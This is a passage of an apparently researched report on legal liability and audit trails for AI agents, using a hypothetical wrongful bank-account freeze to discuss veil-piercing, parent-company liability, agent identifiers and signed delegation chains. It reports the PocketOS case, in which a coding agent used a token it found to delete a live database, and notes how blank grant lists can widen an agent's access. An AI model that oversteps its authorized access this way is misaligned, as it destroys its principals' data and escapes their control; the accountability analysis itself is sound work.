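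An audit trail could supply that evidence for Harbour. Suppose the matching agent picks about one wrong debtor a day, as a 99.9% accurate one would at Collections' pace, and the approval step catches none of these errors. If a typical wrongful freeze cost its victim only $5,000, Collections' $70,000 would cover the losses from about two weeks of operation. According to Open Casebook, courts that consider capital look at how much a company had when it was formed or when it substantially expanded, since a shortage at other times may just mean that business is bad. If Collections filed 40 cases a day before it introduced agents, a claimant could argue that introducing them was a substantial expansion. Deployment records would then show when Holdings should have added capital or insurance.

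Courts often mention missing board minutes and skipped meetings, but these factors are weaker here. Under many state LLC statutes, neglecting such formalities is not a ground for making the owners liable. An agent could also produce minutes for every meeting that Collections was supposed to hold, so a neat set of minutes would show little about who made the decisions.

Many corporate groups pool their cash for convenience, so the nightly transfer of revenue needs a closer look. Open Casebook notes that pooling is typically not a problem if separate accounts track how much belongs to each company. Such accounts might even let the woman collect her money without piercing. If they show that Holdings is holding $300,000 for Collections, then Holdings owes Collections that money, and a creditor with a judgment against Collections can usually seize the debt. If nobody kept accounts, the mixing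 of funds supports piercing.

Holdings' best answer would be that the transfers were dividends, which Collections no longer owns. State laws on voidable transfers may still let a creditor recover them if Collections received nothing of reasonably equivalent value in return and kept unreasonably little for the business it was doing. The ledger entry for each transfer, and any resolution authorizing it, could therefore help her more than anything in the agents' logs.

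### What has moved American courts

Robert Thompson's 1991 study, *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, counted about 1,600 reported decisions and found that courts pierced the veil in roughly 40% of them. Claimants succeeded in about 42% of contract cases but only about 31% of tort cases. This was surprising, since someone who signs a contract can check the company's finances first and an injured pedestrian cannot. Peter Oh's larger 2010 study, covering 2,908 cases, found that tort claims succeeded somewhat more often than contract claims. So the fact that the woman never agreed to deal with Collections does not clearly hurt her chances. But neither study gives the probability that she would win, because both leave out claims that settled early or that nobody thought worth bringing.

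In 2014 Jonathan Macey and Joshua Mitts argued that judges pierce the corporate veil for only three reasons: to carry out a statute or regulation, to prevent fraud or misrepresentation by shareholders, or to protect the values of bankruptcy law, such as fair treatment of creditors. They read and classified 1,000 opinions, trained a simple statistical model on them, and used it to predict the outcomes of another 8,380. The model agreed with their classifications 76.6% of the time. Their list left out thin capital and failure to follow corporate formalities, which lawyers had long considered important.

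Douglas Barnard and Oh repeated the exercise with newer tools in *Humans, Machines, and the Corporate Veil* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, April 2026). They classified 1,000 opinions themselves and had the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet classify opinions without seeing their answers. They then used another model to combine Claude's predictions with those of a simple model like the 2014 one, and applied it to 16,202 more opinions. This time, capital and formalities did matter. Combinations of words and phrases mattered more than any traditional factor, and Barnard and Oh take this as a sign that judges reason conditionally rather than just adding up factors.

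That reading is plausible, though the reasons a judge gives in an opinion may differ from those that persuaded the judge. It suggests that a claimant should prove how the facts fit together. Thin capital looks worse if Holdings knew the error rate, and a nightly transfer looks worse if it continued after complaints arrived. To show either, she would need reliably dated records from both the agents and the accounts department.

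### When a company hides the real actor

English courts pierce the veil much less readily. The UK Supreme Court case *Prest v Petrodel Resources Limited* (2013) arose from the divorce of Michael and Yasmin Prest. She wanted her settlement to include seven UK properties owned by companies he controlled. The trial judge found that he drew on the companies' money whenever he liked, and that none of them had ever had an independent director. One director appeared to have been the couple's cleaner on the island of Nevis. Michael Prest testified that one of the companies was owned by its own subsidiary.

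An American court might have regarded this as a clear case of domination. The UK Supreme Court refused to pierce the veil because the husband had not used the companies to evade any obligation to his wife. She still won the properties, because the court found that the companies held them on trust for him. It inferred this partly from evidence about who had paid for the properties and partly from his and the companies' failure to produce documents.

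Lord Sumption, who gave the main judgment, distinguished evasion from concealment. Evasion occurs when someone who already owes a legal obligation uses a company to defeat it, and a court may pierce the veil only in that situation. In *Gilford Motor Co v Horne* (1933), for example, a former managing director had promised not to solicit his old employer's customers, then did so through a new company. Concealment occurs when a company merely hides who acted. Courts can still identify the real actors, "assuming their identity is legally relevant", according to the passage quoted in IndiaCorpLaw's *Petrodel v Prest* (2013). The court finds out who did what and applies the ordinary law, without disregarding any company. Other judges were less sure that the two categories cover everything, and Lord Clarke noted that counsel had not argued the distinction.

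Audit trails are particularly useful against concealment. Suppose the freezing papers carry Collections' name, but the access records show that an employee of Holdings lowered the matching threshold a week earlier. The court can find that Holdings made the change without deciding whether Collections was a sham. Under the condition in Lord Sumption's statement, the woman must still have a legal claim against whoever lowered the threshold, and proving who that was does not give her one.

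The evasion principle would probably not help her. Holdings owed her nothing when it set up Collections, and in *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990) the English Court of Appeal accepted that a group may use a subsidiary to keep future liabilities away from the rest of the group. Evasion would become relevant if a court banned Collections from making automated filings and Holdings moved the work to a new company. In a similar Texas case, state law barred a corporation from selling certain goods on both Saturday and Sunday, so a shop owner formed a second corporation to run the shop on Sundays with the same staff and stock. Open Casebook recounts that the court did not accept the arrangement. With agents, such a switch might take minutes, and the evidence would be instructions, model versions and login credentials that match across the two companies.

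### When the parent did something wrong itself

A parent company can also be liable for its own acts, whether or not a court pierces the corporate veil. *United States v Bestfoods* (1998) concerned waste leaking from drums at a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan. A subsidiary of CPC ran the plant from 1965 to 1972. The trial court held CPC liable for the clean-up, largely because CPC had chosen the subsidiary's directors and filled its senior posts with CPC officials.

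The US Supreme Court thought the trial court should have examined CPC's relationship with the plant, not its relationship with the subsidiary. Control over the subsidiary did not make CPC an operator of the plant under the federal clean-up statute, unless there were grounds for piercing the corporate veil. CPC would be directly liable if it had managed the plant itself, particularly the disposal of waste or compliance with environmental rules. The Court also presumed that people who held posts at both companies were acting for the subsidiary when they made decisions about its business. One CPC official, G. R. D. Williams, had no post at the subsidiary but had played a prominent part in its environmental policy. The Court sent the case back for more findings about what Williams had done at the plant.

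At Harbour, the filing pipeline is the equivalent of the plant. Appointing Collections' managers and reviewing its budget would be normal for a parent. Editing the orchestrator's instructions, or ordering it to skip a second search, would be closer to running the pipeline. If the person who made the change worked for both companies, an access log that recorded only a name wouldn't show which one they were acting for. The log should also record the person's employer on that date and the role in which they made the change. A claimant could then look for Harbour's counterpart to Williams, someone who could change the agents but had no job at Collections.

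*Bestfoods* interpreted one statute, so a claimant in an ordinary negligence case must also show that the parent owed a duty of care. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), 1,826 Zambian villagers alleged that a copper mine had polluted the water they used for drinking and farming. They sued both the company that ran the mine and its British parent, Vedanta. The UK Supreme Court allowed the case to continue in England. It reasoned that owning a subsidiary gives a parent the opportunity to control it but does not create a duty to outsiders. The duty depends on how far the parent took over, directed, supervised or advised on the activity that caused the harm. The court considered it arguable that Vedanta had done enough, based on Vedanta's published statements about its oversight of the mine and the training and policies it provided. The parties settled in 2021 without admission of liability, so no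 court decided whether Vedanta was responsible.

The court in *Vedanta* added that a parent might be liable for a defective policy that its subsidiaries simply carried out. Many firms would naturally write one set of agent instructions and copy it to every subsidiary. If Holdings wrote a template that treated a matching surname and city as sufficient, and Collections installed it unchanged, the template could be better evidence against Holdings than its shareholding.

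The Illinois case *Forsythe v Clark USA* (2007) is a closer precedent on targets. Two workers had died in a refinery fire, and their families blamed budget cuts imposed by the refinery's parent company. The state's Supreme Court held that a parent could be liable if it dictated an overall business and budget strategy and carried it out through its own specific directions, disregarding the subsidiary's interests and the foreseeable risk of injury. Setting a tight budget was not enough. Under that approach, a yearly revenue target from Holdings would prove little, but an instruction to clear 900 filings a day with one approver would be much more serious, especially if someone at Collections had warned that the checks would fail.

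Agent records therefore help most with claims about the parent's own conduct. In those claims, the parties dispute who changed an instruction, who set the pace of work and who could have stopped the filing, and the records can establish these facts. In a piercing claim, the same records would help to prove control and to compare the company's risk with its capital, but the claimant would still need financial records and proof of some further injustice. The woman should plead both claims. If she could afford to investigate only one, the pipeline's change history would be a better place to start than Collections' minute book.

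### Companies run by AI

These doctrines rest on the assumption that a person or another company owns the subsidiary. Lynn LoPucki questioned that assumption in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), building on a method described by another law professor, Shawn Bayern. In that method, someone forms an LLC, adopts an operating agreement that gives an algorithm control, and then withdraws, leaving no human member. LoPucki feared that such entities would be especially useful to criminals, since nobody can imprison an algorithm. Veil-piercing would achieve nothing against a company with no owner. A victim would have to find the people who set it up, paid for its computing or profited from it, and sue them for what they had done.

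In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose instead a more transparent kind of company for AI-run businesses. AI systems would manage this "A-corp", short for algorithmic corporation, and identifiable humans would own it. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its founders would have to disclose who owned it, and a change of owner would take effect only when publicly recorded. By comparison, many American states let an LLC keep its owners' names private.

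The A-corp would act through a secret digital key. An AI manager holding the key could give other agents limited permissions, for example to spend up to $100. Each action would carry a digital signature, which investigators could trace back through those permissions to the A-corp and its owners. Arbel and colleagues would treat anything signed with the A-corp's credentials as the A-corp's own act, so it could not argue, as an employer can about an employee, that an agent had gone beyond its job.

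If Collections had been an A-corp, the filing would undeniably have been its act, and a public register would have named its human owners. But the woman would still be $110,000 short. Arbel and colleagues favor limited liability by default. They point out that the owners would still lose their investment, that veil-piercing and direct liability would remain available, and that people are more likely to adopt a form that protects them. They also argue that making owners pay for harm they could not practicably have prevented would deter nothing.

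The argument about prevention is weak for a business like Harbour's. Holdings may have been unable to prevent this mistake, but it could choose how many filings Collections made, how much checking it paid for and how much capital it left there. Liability for the whole loss would give it a reason to choose more carefully. An A-corp could also make it harder to pierce the corporate veil. American courts look for an owner who dominated the company, while an A-corp's owner could truthfully say that the AI ran everything. To hold that owner liable, a court would have to treat the decision to release an autonomous business with too little capital as the misconduct, and existing tests do not clearly provide for that.

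Owners might also create a separate A-corp for every risky task. Arbel and colleagues expect the costs of registration and capital to discourage this, and note that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But the owners of Carlton's taxis found it worthwhile to form ten companies for about twenty cabs, and software could make forming companies cheaper still. An A-corp would clarify who acted, but it would also put another company between the victim and the owners' money unless the law required capital or insurance in proportion to its activity. The proposal allows stronger rules, including broader veil-piercing and, if necessary, unlimited liability.

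On 29 May 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's Congress a bill that would let companies operate through AI agents without employees. According to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, such a company would have to include the word "Automated" in its name and answer with its own assets for harm that its agents caused. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, the three A-corp scholars support that liability rule but call the naming requirement "a label, not a leash". They object that the bill has no registry of digital keys or disclosure of ultimate owners, so a victim may not be able to tell whose agents did the damage.

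Their criticism fits the bill's ordinary automated companies better than its form for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), whose members coordinate through software on a blockchain. The draft requires a DAO to have human administrators, to admit only members whose identity it has checked, and to keep digital records that let others reconstruct its finances later. It would also make the promoter, the person who sets up the DAO, liable for its early obligations. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) presents this as making a human liable for the debts, but the promoter's liability to outsiders would end once the DAO was properly registered. Someone harmed a year later could recover only from the DAO's assets, unless an administrator had personally done something wrong.

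Registering under the Argentine form could considerably benefit members of a DAO that has not formed a company, because it would give them a corporate veil. People who run a business together without forming a company can be liable as partners for all its debts. In *Sarcuni v bZx DAO* (2023), a federal judge in California let victims of a $55 million cryptocurrency theft pursue claims on that basis against people with voting rights in a DAO.

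Milei argues that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate. It would make them easier to identify, but would not ensure that they can pay. La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026) reports that a Senate committee resumed debate on the bill in August 2026 and that specialists took different positions. Another bill, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies, and its subjects include human responsibility and the identification of real owners.

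### The records for a claim against Holdings

Most of the useful records would be outside the agents' logs, in contracts, invoices and bank statements, and many would belong to Holdings. Some of these records prove little alone. For example, an invoice might show that Holdings paid for computing, but a parent company may do that simply because it negotiated a group discount. The invoice would prove more if Holdings' staff also held the administrator password and Collections' managers could not change the settings.

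| What the court needs to know | Record that proves it | What to look for at Harbour | Where it helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the agents' goals | Dated versions of instructions, thresholds and targets, with the employer and role of whoever changed them | Whether Holdings set only a revenue target or also the 900 filings a day and the standard for a match | Holdings' own liability, and the injustice part of piercing |
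| Who held the credentials and vendor contracts | Signed contracts, lists of administrators and login history | Whether anyone with no post at Collections could change or stop the pipeline | Holdings' own liability, and finding a concealed actor |
| Who paid for computing | Invoices from vendors and cloud providers, and charges between the two companies | Whether Holdings paid vendors A and B, and whether it billed Collections for its share | Control, but only alongside other evidence |
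| Where the money went | Bank statements, the ledger of nightly transfers and any dividend resolutions | How much Holdings owed Collections on the day of the freeze, or what Collections received in return | Seizing a debt, recovering transfers, or piercing for mixed funds |
| What capital and insurance stood behind the risk | Opening accounts, insurance policies, daily filing volumes and known error rates | Whether anyone reconsidered the $70,000 when agents increased the number of filings | Piercing for inadequate capital |
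| Whether Collections made its own decisions | Messages and approvals from the time, as well as formal minutes | Whether its managers ever rejected a target or slowed the filings | The control part of piercing |

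## Identifying the agent and the person or company behind it

A log entry such as "match returned, 10:42" helps a court only if the court can tell which software returned the match and who was running it. An agent identifier is a label for a particular agent, or for one running copy of it, that links to records of who built the agent, who operates it and who authorized it to act.

### What the label refers to

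"Vendor B's matching agent" could mean the underlying model, which another firm may have built and thousands of customers may share. It could mean Collections' deployment, with the matching threshold Collections uses. It could also mean the copy that started at 10:41, searched for one debtor and shut down a minute later. A label on the model would help a court find out whether the same error happened elsewhere, and a label on the deployment would lead to its settings. Only a label on the running copy would lead to the information the software had when it picked the wrong person. The model, the deployment and the copy can't pay damages, so the trail must also lead to a legal person.

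In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed labeling each running copy of an AI system, which they call an instance. An instance is roughly one chat session, with one user and one history of interaction. They compare its identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which picks out a single Boeing 747 but can also lead to information about others of that type. Existing labels are too coarse to identify an instance. A user account distinguishes between customers, but not between two sessions that the same customer starts. A token, the digital pass that a program presents to an online service, usually identifies only the user or device, and only to that service. A program can also announce its own name, but any attacker could announce the same one.

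An ID in this sense contains the identifier and any information the issuer attaches, such as safety documentation, past incidents or a list of other instances that the identified instance created. Links between instances are particularly useful in a pipeline. In one of the paper's examples, a user tells an agent to run a personalized influence campaign, and the agent creates a separate copy of itself for each target. If every copy's ID links to the original, an investigator who finds one copy can identify the instance that started the campaign. At Harbour, similar links would connect the copy that picked the wrong name to the orchestrator's request.

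Whoever receives an ID must be able to check that nobody altered it on the way, that the stated issuer issued it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Digital signatures help prevent forgery because they are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with a matching public key. But the wrong agent can still present a genuine ID, just as a stolen car can carry a genuine license plate, so the issuer also has to tie the ID to what the agent sends. Chan and colleagues leave aside chains in which one firm runs a system for a second firm, which modifies it and offers it to its own customers. Vendor B may be part of such a chain, and a court would then need identifying records from each firm.

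Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity, which ties an AI's action to a human principal, from thick identity, which separates one AI agent from another as a lasting unit with coherent goals. Thick identity is meant to let the law impose consequences on the agent itself. In their example, set in 2030, a home user accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up the internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and brings in some cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy that approved the connection.

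Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity is not enough, because people often cannot predict or monitor what their agents do. They point out that the law holds both employees and their employers liable for the employees' wrongs. But punishing an agent could work only if the agent had something to lose, which is partly why they propose the A-corp. Vicarious liability and veil-piercing both end in a claim against a person or an ordinary company, so an audit trail for those claims does not need thick identity. The court still has to distinguish the matching agent from the orchestrator to find where the error began, but instance identifiers are enough for that, whatever goals the two agents have.

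### A signed grant from the user to the agent

Knowing who acted does not establish that anyone allowed the action. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to prove both with login systems that websites already use. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give one service limited access to another, as when a calendar app reads an itinerary from an airline. OpenID Connect adds information about who the user is, which comes from an identity provider, such as Google when someone logs in to a shop with a Google account.

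In one design, the user logs in to the identity provider, which issues a signed token describing the user. The user then registers the agent, which gets its own token with a unique identifier and, if useful, a description of its abilities and limits. Finally, the user signs a delegation token authorizing the agent to act. This token refers to the other two by their hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents that change if the contents change, so nobody can substitute a different user or agent without detection. The delegation token also sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether the user has withdrawn it. A bank or website can check all three tokens before it lets the agent act.

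South and colleagues would express the limits as lists of permitted files, databases and services, because ordinary software can enforce them. Instructions in plain English are easier to write, but a phrase like "sensitive data" is ambiguous, and an attacker may be able to trick the model that interprets it. They suggest having a language model translate the user's instruction into a formal rule for the user to check. They propose a similar check when one agent asks another for help. If a project management agent requests financial data from an accounting agent, the accounting agent would reply with a precise statement of what it believes it may read, and the user or the first agent would approve that statement.

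A longer chain needs a rule that each grant can only narrow the one before it. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a system that works back from the last grant to the first, checking each one's signature, whether its limits stay within those of the grant before it, and whether anyone has revoked it. A list of everyone who took part is easier to produce but proves less. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) uses a single signed token that names both the user and the agent, and each further handoff adds another name. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording a chain this way does not reduce the permission at each step. A court could use the list to see who was involved, but it would need other evidence of what each one was allowed to do.

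Even if software checks each grant against the one before it, an agent can end up with more access than the first grant allowed. In *NostrAgent* (2026), another design for signed grants, an empty list of resources means no restriction. Suppose Collections lets the orchestrator search records in one county, and the orchestrator leaves the list blank when it passes the task on. The next grant could then cover the whole country, because the software compares it only with the blank one. A court should therefore examine the full chain of grants rather than rely on a note that each check passed.

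In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments that reliably met their three conditions from start to finish. The conditions were that every important action be traceable to a human, stay within what that human had delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards.

### Three handoffs at Harbour

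Suppose Harbour had used signed, narrowing grants on the day of the freeze. South and colleagues start with a human user, but here the principal is a company. The first grant therefore needs a credential showing that the person who signed it was authorized to act for Collections. If that person worked for Holdings, the grant would support a claim against Holdings itself. The table follows one debt, which Collections keeps in file 4471.

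| Handoff | What the grant allows | What the receiver can verify | What the receiver cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collections to vendor A's orchestrator | Find the debtor in file 4471 and prepare a freeze before 6 p.m., using one outside matching service | A manager with authority to act for Collections signed the grant, and it is still in force | Whether the file is accurate, or whether Holdings told the manager what to sign |
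| Orchestrator to vendor B's matching agent | Search address records for that debtor for ten minutes, without changing anything | The orchestrator holds a grant from Collections that lets it pass on this kind of search | Whether the orchestrator copied the debtor's details correctly |
| Orchestrator to filing tool | File one freeze against the person matched to file 4471, once a Collections employee approves | The chain leads back to Collections, and a Collections employee signed the approval | Whether the match is right, or whether the employee read it |

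Each receiver should check a request before starting work on it. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) gives a procedure for four participants handling a reimbursement. The receiver confirms that the sender is the party named as the current caller, that the request was meant for the receiver, and that the permission is the one tied to this chain of requests. If a required check fails, the receiver does not carry out the request or pass it on.

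The grants would help with some of the legal questions about the vendors. Whether vendor B was a subagent depends partly on whether Collections had allowed vendor A to bring in others, and the first grant shows whether it had. If the second grant mentioned that the match would be used to freeze a bank account, vendor B would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen that use. Vendor B could reply that only its software received the message, but its staff could have read the message in the logs.

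Grants could also distinguish between companies that share an agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme in which a shared agent stays available as long as one independent grant remains valid. If Holdings owned several collection companies that shared one matching agent, the grants would show which company each search was for.

Even if every signature in the Harbour chain is valid, the freeze could still be wrong. The grants prove that Collections allowed a filing against whoever matched file 4471, but not that the woman was that person. Collections could reduce the risk by putting the debtor's date of birth in the first grant and having the filing tool reject any match with a different date. If her date of birth differed from the debtor's, the tool would have stopped the filing without relying on an employee's 20-second glance. If the file contained the wrong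 date, the tool would have let the filing through, but the signed grant would show that the error came from Collections.

The woman couldn't check any of this on the day because nobody sent her the grants. The bank and the court could at least confirm that Collections was behind the papers. Once she complained, Collections could revoke the first grant, and a tool that checked for revocation would reject any further filing under it. Revocation wouldn't unfreeze her account, but its date would help show when Collections accepted that something had gone wrong.

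### Connecting an identifier to a legal person

The simplest way to identify an agent is to use the internet's existing domain names. When a browser connects securely to a website, it checks a certificate confirming that the site belongs to that domain. An agent could use a certificate in the same way to prove that it operates from its vendor's domain. That would make impersonation harder, but control of a domain does not by itself show which company is behind it, let alone who owns that company.

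Hood (2026) proposes a more direct link between an agent and its owner in *AGTP Identifier Chain*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body. Every agent would have a signed founding document, and its Agent-ID would be the hash of that document. The document would contain an Owner-ID, which must lead to the legal identity of a person or organization. If the agent were transferred to a new owner, it would need a new founding document and therefore a new Agent-ID, which would keep its earlier actions tied to the earlier owner. Further identifiers would group the agent's actions by session and task.

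This is close to what a court would want, but it is one person's proposal and has no formal standing at the IETF. The version of 1 June 2026 was due to expire on 3 December 2026. *InterSAGE* (2026) lists another IETF draft, HDP, which focuses on recording the chain from a human to an agent.

An Owner-ID could be a number from a company register. That would distinguish Harbour Collections LLC from companies with similar names, so the woman would know whom to sue first. She might not be able to trace Holdings from it, because the register might not list the company's owners.

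China has built a system that hides the name of an AI agent's owner from everyone the agent deals with. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), who helped build it, describe it in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. A person proves their identity once, with a face check, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry then gives the State Information Center, a public institution under the national planning agency, a reference number but no name. The center links that number to the person's agents. Any other organization would receive a different number for the same person, so the two could not use these numbers, called pairwise pseudonyms, to combine their records.

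A website that deals with the agent learns only that a verified person is behind it. To find out who, a legal authority must first compel the center to disclose the number linked to the agent, then compel the ministry to match that number to a name. For companies, the system checks the official register of organizations instead. Each agent also has a public address that looks like an email address, issued by the body that runs China's .cn domain. He and colleagues planned a public launch for the third quarter of 2026.

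In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still planning the identity work under its AI Agent Standards Initiative. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026) outlined a possible project for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). The project would look at ways to trace an action to the agent that performed it and then to the human who delegated the permission, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

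The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference talk on 10 November, describes a demonstration project as planned, but NCCoE's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still called the project "potential" that month. ("SI" is short for "Super Intelligence", the US government's current name for AI.) By then the center had published a summary of the responses and was taking further comments on a rolling basis. Vendors A and B therefore have no finished NIST guide to agent identity, though they can already use established standards such as OAuth 2.0.

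### How identifiers fail

Shared accounts are probably the most common problem. In the NIST blog post *Back to the Future*, which is based partly on comments NIST received, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn that people routinely give agents their passwords or let agents run under their user accounts. The log then records the agent's actions as the human's. If Harbour's filing tool used the approving employee's login, software might have made some of the 900 approvals that day, and the employee would have trouble proving it. Fisher and Galluzzo recommend giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person or system operating it.

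Even when an agent has a separate identifier, copying can make it impossible to tell which agent acted. In the Chinese system, agents that a parent agent creates can use the parent's secret key, so their signatures look identical. He and colleagues acknowledge that an investigator could trace an action to the group but not to the agent that performed it. A claimant could still find the owner, but a court might not be able to find where an error began. Short-lived agents can also be hard to trace, because an identifier is of little use if the firm deletes the associated records when the agent shuts down. Chan and colleagues suggest keeping IDs accessible for a period that depends on the use, as banks must keep their records for set periods.

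An identifier can also lead to a real legal person who is not the one responsible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers a user who hides behind a shell company, and He and colleagues expect a black market in people willing to register agents for someone else. In their system a person goes through the identity check only once, so one recruit could register any number of agents. Collections is a real business with employees, but the woman faces a similar problem if the trail ends there. An identifier cannot show who controlled Collections, so she would need other records to connect it to Holdings.

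PocketOS's coding agent used borrowed credentials to delete the company's live database in nine seconds on 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Crane, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the token the agent found was meant for adding and removing web domains. Crane had not realized that it could also delete data. In the hosting company Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reports that Railway's system authenticated the request and carried it out as it would have for any other program.

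The two accounts differ on whether PocketOS could have avoided the problem. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds of token, including one for a single project, but concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. Railway later recovered the data and added a 48-hour delay before deletions through this route become permanent.

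The token identified PocketOS's account, but Railway could not tell from it that an agent was using it, that Crane had created it for domains, or that the agent's task concerned a test environment. A court that relied on the token's permission setting would misjudge what PocketOS had authorized, because the setting allowed a deletion that nobody at the company wanted. Railway would have a better argument from apparent authority, since it received a valid token from its customer's account and had no obvious reason to doubt it.

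A delegation token limited to the test environment would have given Railway a reason to refuse. Fisher and Galluzzo also recommend tokens that work only with a secret key held by the intended user, which can prevent an agent that merely finds a token in a file from using it. Either measure would give a court better evidence of who had authority to do what.

### The surveillance objection

A system that can trace every agent to its owner can also record much of what the owner does. South and colleagues warn that an identity provider could follow a user's agents across services and build a detailed profile. *Private Again* (2026) suggests that an agent could instead browse, pay and receive goods without revealing whom it represents, so a retailer would have no information about the customer's background on which to discriminate. The article also notes that this anonymity removes the evidence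 someone would need to prove discrimination.

Pseudonyms are the usual way to protect privacy. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025) proposes giving each service a different identifier for the same person, so that services cannot combine their records but regulators keep some oversight. This works less well for agents that need a stable public address. He et al. point out that behavior can also reveal identity. For example, an agent that books one household's appointments largely reveals which household it serves.

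Requiring a legal order before anyone can learn the name protects people against businesses, but not against a government that controls the process, as He and colleagues acknowledge. The Chinese ministry and the State Information Center are separate bodies, but both belong to the same state, which can compel them, and no technical barrier would stop an improper request. The person gets no notice, and no outside body can currently combine the two sets of logs to check for abuse. The center can also see which agents belong to the same unnamed person, and can block them all if an authorized government agency asks. He and colleagues leave open whether Chinese courts would restrain these powers.

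A stronger design would divide the power to unmask among several parties, making it mathematically impossible unless a minimum number of them cooperated. He and his colleagues accept that this would resist abuse better, but argue that managing the keys for a whole country would be difficult and that the state would probably still appoint the parties.

Another reply is to require identifiers only where agents can do serious harm. Chan and colleagues think the case for identifiers is strongest when agents make financial transactions or contact real people. They would let agents without identifiers keep using services, perhaps at a limited rate. Hood, by contrast, wants systems that follow the draft to refuse any agent whose identifier they cannot trace. Chan and colleagues' approach seems better, because most of what agents do, such as looking up a train time, will never lead to a lawsuit.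 An agent that freezes a stranger's bank account, though, would clearly need an identifier.

The objection is also much weaker for companies than for individuals. He and colleagues note that an organization's identity is largely public record, and Collections had to name itself as the creditor to freeze the account, so it would lose little privacy if its agents carried its name openly. Individuals have a better claim to a pseudonym, but the rules for unmasking them must cover civil claims. The victim of a careless agent usually has only a civil claim, and would have nobody to sue if courts could unmask owners only in criminal cases. He and colleagues list civil disputes among the uses into which a tracing power meant for serious crime might improperly expand, which is a reasonable fear about a government's own use of the power. For a victim's claim, a judge could require the claimant to show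 a plausible case before ordering disclosure, and could let the agent's owner object before the claimant learns the name.

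## What to record at each step

A signed grant shows what an agent had permission to do, but a court also needs to know what the agent did. The record of each step should contain whatever helps prove a fact on which vicarious liability, veil-piercing or a negligence claim depends. The facts set out in earlier sections require nine fields.

| Field | What to store | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|---|
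| Acting agent and version | The running copy's identifier, with its model, software and settings | Whose product made the error |
| Principal | The company the agent was working for | The relationship that vicarious liability requires |
| Authority in force | The grant that covered the step, with its limits at that moment | Actual authority, and whether one supplier could bring in another |
| Instruction received | The full text and its sender | The assigned task, and who directed the work |
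| Data relied on | The information the agent received, in the version it received | What a careful person would have noticed |
| Tool called | The tool, the exact inputs and the account used | The access that came with the task, and how the act looked to outsiders |
| Result | The output, including errors, refusals and retries | The harmful act, and where wrong information first appeared |
| Human approval | The person, employer and role, what the screen showed, and the times of opening and decision | Whether the employee was careless or the check could never have worked |
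| Record it follows from | The identifiers of the earlier records whose output this step used | The link between the harm and everyone further up the chain |

Some of these fields are easy to fill in badly. *Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, describes a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned. At Harbour, such a log would show that the matching agent had searched for the debtor, but not whether it had seen two different dates of birth. The log also needs to identify which version of the data the agent saw. If the debtor's file contained a wrong date and Collections corrected it after the complaint, a court that saw only the corrected file might blame vendor B for Collections' mistake.

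Nian and colleagues say that retries, approvals and handoffs are often missing from logs, and that the gaps are ambiguous. If a log contains no second search, the agent may never have run one, or it may have run one that nobody recorded. They suggest that telling these cases apart may require explicit markers at the start and end of each phase. An entry reading "second search skipped under rule 12" would help the woman with the frozen account much more than a gap would.

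The time spent on an approval needs context too. The twenty seconds measure how long the screen was open, which may be longer than the employee spent reading it. The employee's record on other filings would help to interpret that figure. Ojewale and colleagues make a similar point about a hypothetical assistant that drafts doctors' notes. To investigate delays in recommended follow-up after abnormal test results, they would want to know how often doctors accepted its drafts with minimal edits. At Harbour, the equivalent is the share of matches the employee rejected, together with the day's target.

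Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant records contains, nobody can decide from those records whether the agents followed it, however many events the log includes. Suppose Collections required approvers to compare dates of birth. A log of 900 approvals that never recorded what was on the screen couldn't show whether the approvers had the dates to compare. A court could still hear the employee's testimony, but the claimant has the burden of proof, so the missing field would usually hurt her case.

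### Why a list of events loses the chain

Most logs list events by time. If Harbour's orchestrator sends out several searches at 10:41 and several matches come back at 10:42, that order doesn't show which search produced which match or who started the work. The log in Nian and colleagues' example of an unrecorded delegation has this gap, and it also omits that the agent chose a third-party add-on while it was running. At Harbour, an unrecorded delegation would make it look as if vendor B's agent had searched for the woman on its own, and a court could not tell whether vendor A's orchestrator had brought vendor B in.

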